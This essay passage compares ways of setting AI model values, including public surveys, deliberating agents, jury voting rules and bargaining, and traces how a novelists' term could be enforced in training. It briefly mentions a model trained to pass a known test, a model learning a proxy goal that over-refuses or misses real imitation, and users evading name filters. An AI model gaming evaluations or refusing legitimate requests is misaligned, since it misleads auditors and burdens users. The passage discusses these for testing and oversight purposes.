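For its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked participants in 19 countries to judge responses instead of principles, ranking four responses to each of at least five prompts. A model that applied the Model Spec ranked the same responses and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI staff decided which changes to adopt and didn't check the final proposals with the participants. Bargainers have to weigh principles against one another, but OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each difference in isolation and never had to make such trade-offs.

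Anthropic has mostly relied on conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributions. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. After one session on how mentors help people keep to their values, researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and it misbehaved less often in several internal tests. A vote or a contract negotiation probably wouldn't have produced that idea. But Anthropic offers these groups no vote and makes no binding commitment to them. It says only that the talks might inform the constitution.

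### Representatives and juries made of software

Few people have time to take part in every decision about a model. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. In a study with 746 participants, most would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed about 70% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation.

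In separate tests, agents had more influence on the result when their instructions told them to be more verbose or less cooperative. So bargaining power can return even where nobody has a legal claim, because a participant who knows how to make her agent stubborn gets more than one who asks it to be reasonable. The designers could limit this by giving every agent the same instructions on how to argue, while letting people supply their own views.

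*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces discussion with voting and makes the values easier to update. In the first stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns a few dimensions along which their preferences differ. It then represents each person as a short list of weights on those dimensions. In the second stage, the AI model proposes several answers, a jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the third stage, the developer recruits new people as values change. It keeps the dimensions and fits only the new people's weights, which takes little data.

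Freedman tested this on invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The jurors had weights for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Juries of 30 considered three questions under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually chose the same answer in seven cases out of nine. When the jurors came from different centuries, the rules usually agreed in only one case out of three. On gender equality, two rules most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, and the other two most often chose the twentieth-century jury's.

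Freedman set the weights by hand, so the test doesn't measure real historical opinion. It does show that the choice of voting rule matters most when a jury is divided, which is also when a developer would most need a rule. Whoever picks the rule therefore has real power, and so does the model that proposes the answers, because jurors can choose only from its list.

Freedman also works out how far a jury can fall behind. If people's values move by at most *δ* in each period, and the jury contains equal numbers recruited in each of the last *n* periods, the delay adds at most

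(*n* − 1)*δ*/2

to the jury's distance from the current population. A jury drawn from the last five years is behind by at most two years' change. A shorter period would keep it more current but leave fewer jurors, so chance would have more effect on who was included. By comparison, the actors' union has to live with its AI terms for four years.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeatedly revising a document and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. These labels would record disagreements that bargained wording can hide. In simulations, the process still worked when half the citizens were bad actors, provided that 75% of the smaller deliberating body had good intentions, so the hard part is selecting that body.

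### Public input and bargaining compared

| | Bargained agreement | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | Freedman's jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Parties with something to withhold | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Simulations of individual people |
| What they are asked | Which terms they will accept | Which principles they support | Which of four answers is best | Which proposed answer is best |
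| How conflict ends | Compromise or no deal | Only widely supported principles stay | Staff decide | A voting rule decides |
| Who enforces the result | A court or arbitrator | The developer | The developer | Whoever runs the system |
| How it changes | New negotiations | New votes and training | Staff revise the document | New jurors replace old ones |

Public input is much better at including people with nothing to sell, but much worse at enforcement. A translator or a forum user could take part in any of the three public methods. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's experiment showed public input can work, but argues that only democratic authorisation, which a company can't get by running a survey, can make the resulting principles legitimate. It also points out that a 50% overlap between the two constitutions means half of the content differed.

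*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend beyond data to a system's objectives, design and infrastructure. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI should advance. A similar body could consider a model's principles, but it would need some way to make developers comply.

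A union or a group of publishers could bargain for a term requiring the developer to hold a public vote on certain principles and either adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing. The voters would still have no contract with the developer, but the union or the publishers could sue if the developer broke the agreement.

### The same values, three different policies

Suppose three groups must share one model, and each scores three possible policies for its behaviour.

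| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 1 | 90 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | **5** | 180 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 3.5 | **196** |

A developer that wants the highest total chooses X, although it is terrible for the third group. One that wants to protect the worst-off group chooses Y. Nash bargaining with a fallback of zero selects Z, which has the highest product. All four of Freedman's voting rules would select X if each group had one vote, because two of the three groups rank it first.

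Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that includes the first three and differs only in a setting for how heavily inequality is penalised. At zero, the rule maximises the average score. At one, it maximises the Nash product with zero as the baseline. As the setting rises without limit, the rule comes to protect only the worst-off, and at two it already chooses Y. The developer has to pick the setting, because the groups' scores don't determine which one is right.

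Suppose the first group is a large company that could build its own model, which would be worth 7 to it. It will reject Y, which is worth only 6. With gains measured from the new fallback, the product is 3 × 9 × 1 = 27 for X and 1 × 7 × 3.5 = 24.5 for Z, so Nash bargaining now chooses X. The third group's score drops from 3.5 to 1, although no group has changed its view of any policy.

The sum still favours X and the minimum still favours Y, because neither depends on what the company could do alone. Votes also stay the same, as long as everyone votes for the policy they prefer. If the developer wants a specification to reflect people's values, this is a strong reason to use one of these rules instead of actual bargaining. The company might still walk away from Y, but then the developer would know it had lost a customer and wouldn't mistake the company's alternative for a moral argument.

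### Whether values should be traded

Some people would object to the whole table, because scoring a policy as 3.5 implies that a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for it. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers consider some values incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Joseph Raz gave the example of people who would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. They think a marriage isn't the kind of thing one exchanges for money, whatever the sum. A group that cares about children's privacy might be just as indignant at an offer of better homework help in return for less privacy.

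The usual reply is that any rule for combining values trades them off against each other, whether or not anyone admits it. Sorensen and colleagues write that "implicit trade-offs are everywhere". A developer that trains a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless decides how much of one to give up for the other when it chooses the mix of training examples. Han and colleagues show that several standard methods for treating groups fairly are mathematically equivalent to known bargaining solutions, so engineers who use these methods may be applying a theory of bargaining without having chosen one.

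This reply is right that the developer can't avoid choosing, but the developer doesn't have to let every value be traded against the others. Bao and colleagues recommend hard limits for some cases, because a single reward score lets a large gain on one value hide a serious violation of another. In the example, the developer could first exclude any policy that scores below 3 for any group, then choose the remaining policy with the highest sum. That would select Z, whatever the company's fallback. A limit of 4 would select Y.

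Someone still has to set the limits, and two hard limits can conflict, as when a chatbot must keep a teenager's secrets but also protect her from serious harm. So the objection is most convincing as a claim about how these choices should be made. A panel could decide that safety comes before secrecy in an emergency and explain why. Its decision would be easier to defend to the teenager than a rule that one side accepted in exchange for better terms on something else.

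### Following one term through training

Suppose novelists and a developer agree that a chatbot won't write substitutes for a living novelist's books without her permission, though it may write short pieces in her style. The developer could act on this agreement at four points.

The first is the training data. The developer can leave out her books, and an auditor with access to the data could search for their text. Outsiders would have trouble checking. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that most tests for whether a text was in a language model's training data did little better than guessing. Removing the books also isn't enough, because the model can learn her style from reviews, quotations and fan fiction, or follow a user's description of it. Removing all of this material would make the permitted birthday poem worse.

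The second is human feedback. Raters could compare pairs of answers and prefer one that offers an original story to a chapter that imitates her. The novelists could check the raters' guidelines and judge a random sample of the same pairs themselves. If they often disagreed with the raters, that would show that the two sides had different ideas of what counts as a substitute.

Accurate ratings can still produce the wrong behaviour if the developer adds them to other scores. If helpfulness counts for 70% of the reward and the novelists' term for 30%, an imitation that scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 on the term gets 6.9. The original story scores 4 and 10, which gives 5.8, so training favours the imitation. An auditor would need to see the weights as well as the ratings.

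A model may also learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, *Positive Alignment*, 2026). For example, the chatbot might learn to refuse whenever it sees a novelist's name. It would then refuse the birthday poem but write a whole novel for someone who described her style without naming her. Testers should try both requests. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. Testers should therefore also vary the facts that are supposed to matter, such as whether the novelist has given permission.

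At the third point, the developer writes the term into the model's constitution or specification. If that document is published, anyone can check that the term is there, but this doesn't prove that the model follows it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of challenging prompts that the company uses to measure how well its models follow the spec, and reports considerable improvement. The novelists would want to test the model with some of their own prompts that the developer hadn't seen, since it could train the model to pass a known test.

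The wording of a term can affect how well a model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) found that models trained on written principles followed prohibitions well but struggled with principles that described good conduct, even though people preferred that kind. "Do not write a substitute for her books" may therefore work better than "respect living novelists". For the same reason, models may follow bargained terms, which tend to be prohibitions, more reliably than the public constitution, which mostly described good conduct.

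The last point is a filter on requests and outputs. Outsiders can test it without access to the model's inner workings, but users can often get round a filter that looks for names, as Suno's critics say they have. A stricter filter would catch more imitations but also block more parodies and student exercises. Testers should count wrongly refused requests as well as prohibited novels, because those refusals would burden readers who didn't sign the agreement.

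Such tests can only show that violations are rare. If 300 independent, representative prompts produce no violation, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar prompts is below about 1%. At 100,000 such requests a month, the model could still write nearly 1,000 substitute novels. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 prompts with no violation. The novelists would have to repeat the test for each new model, so they should negotiate in advance for access, a limit on violations, and an independent judge of what counts as a substitute.
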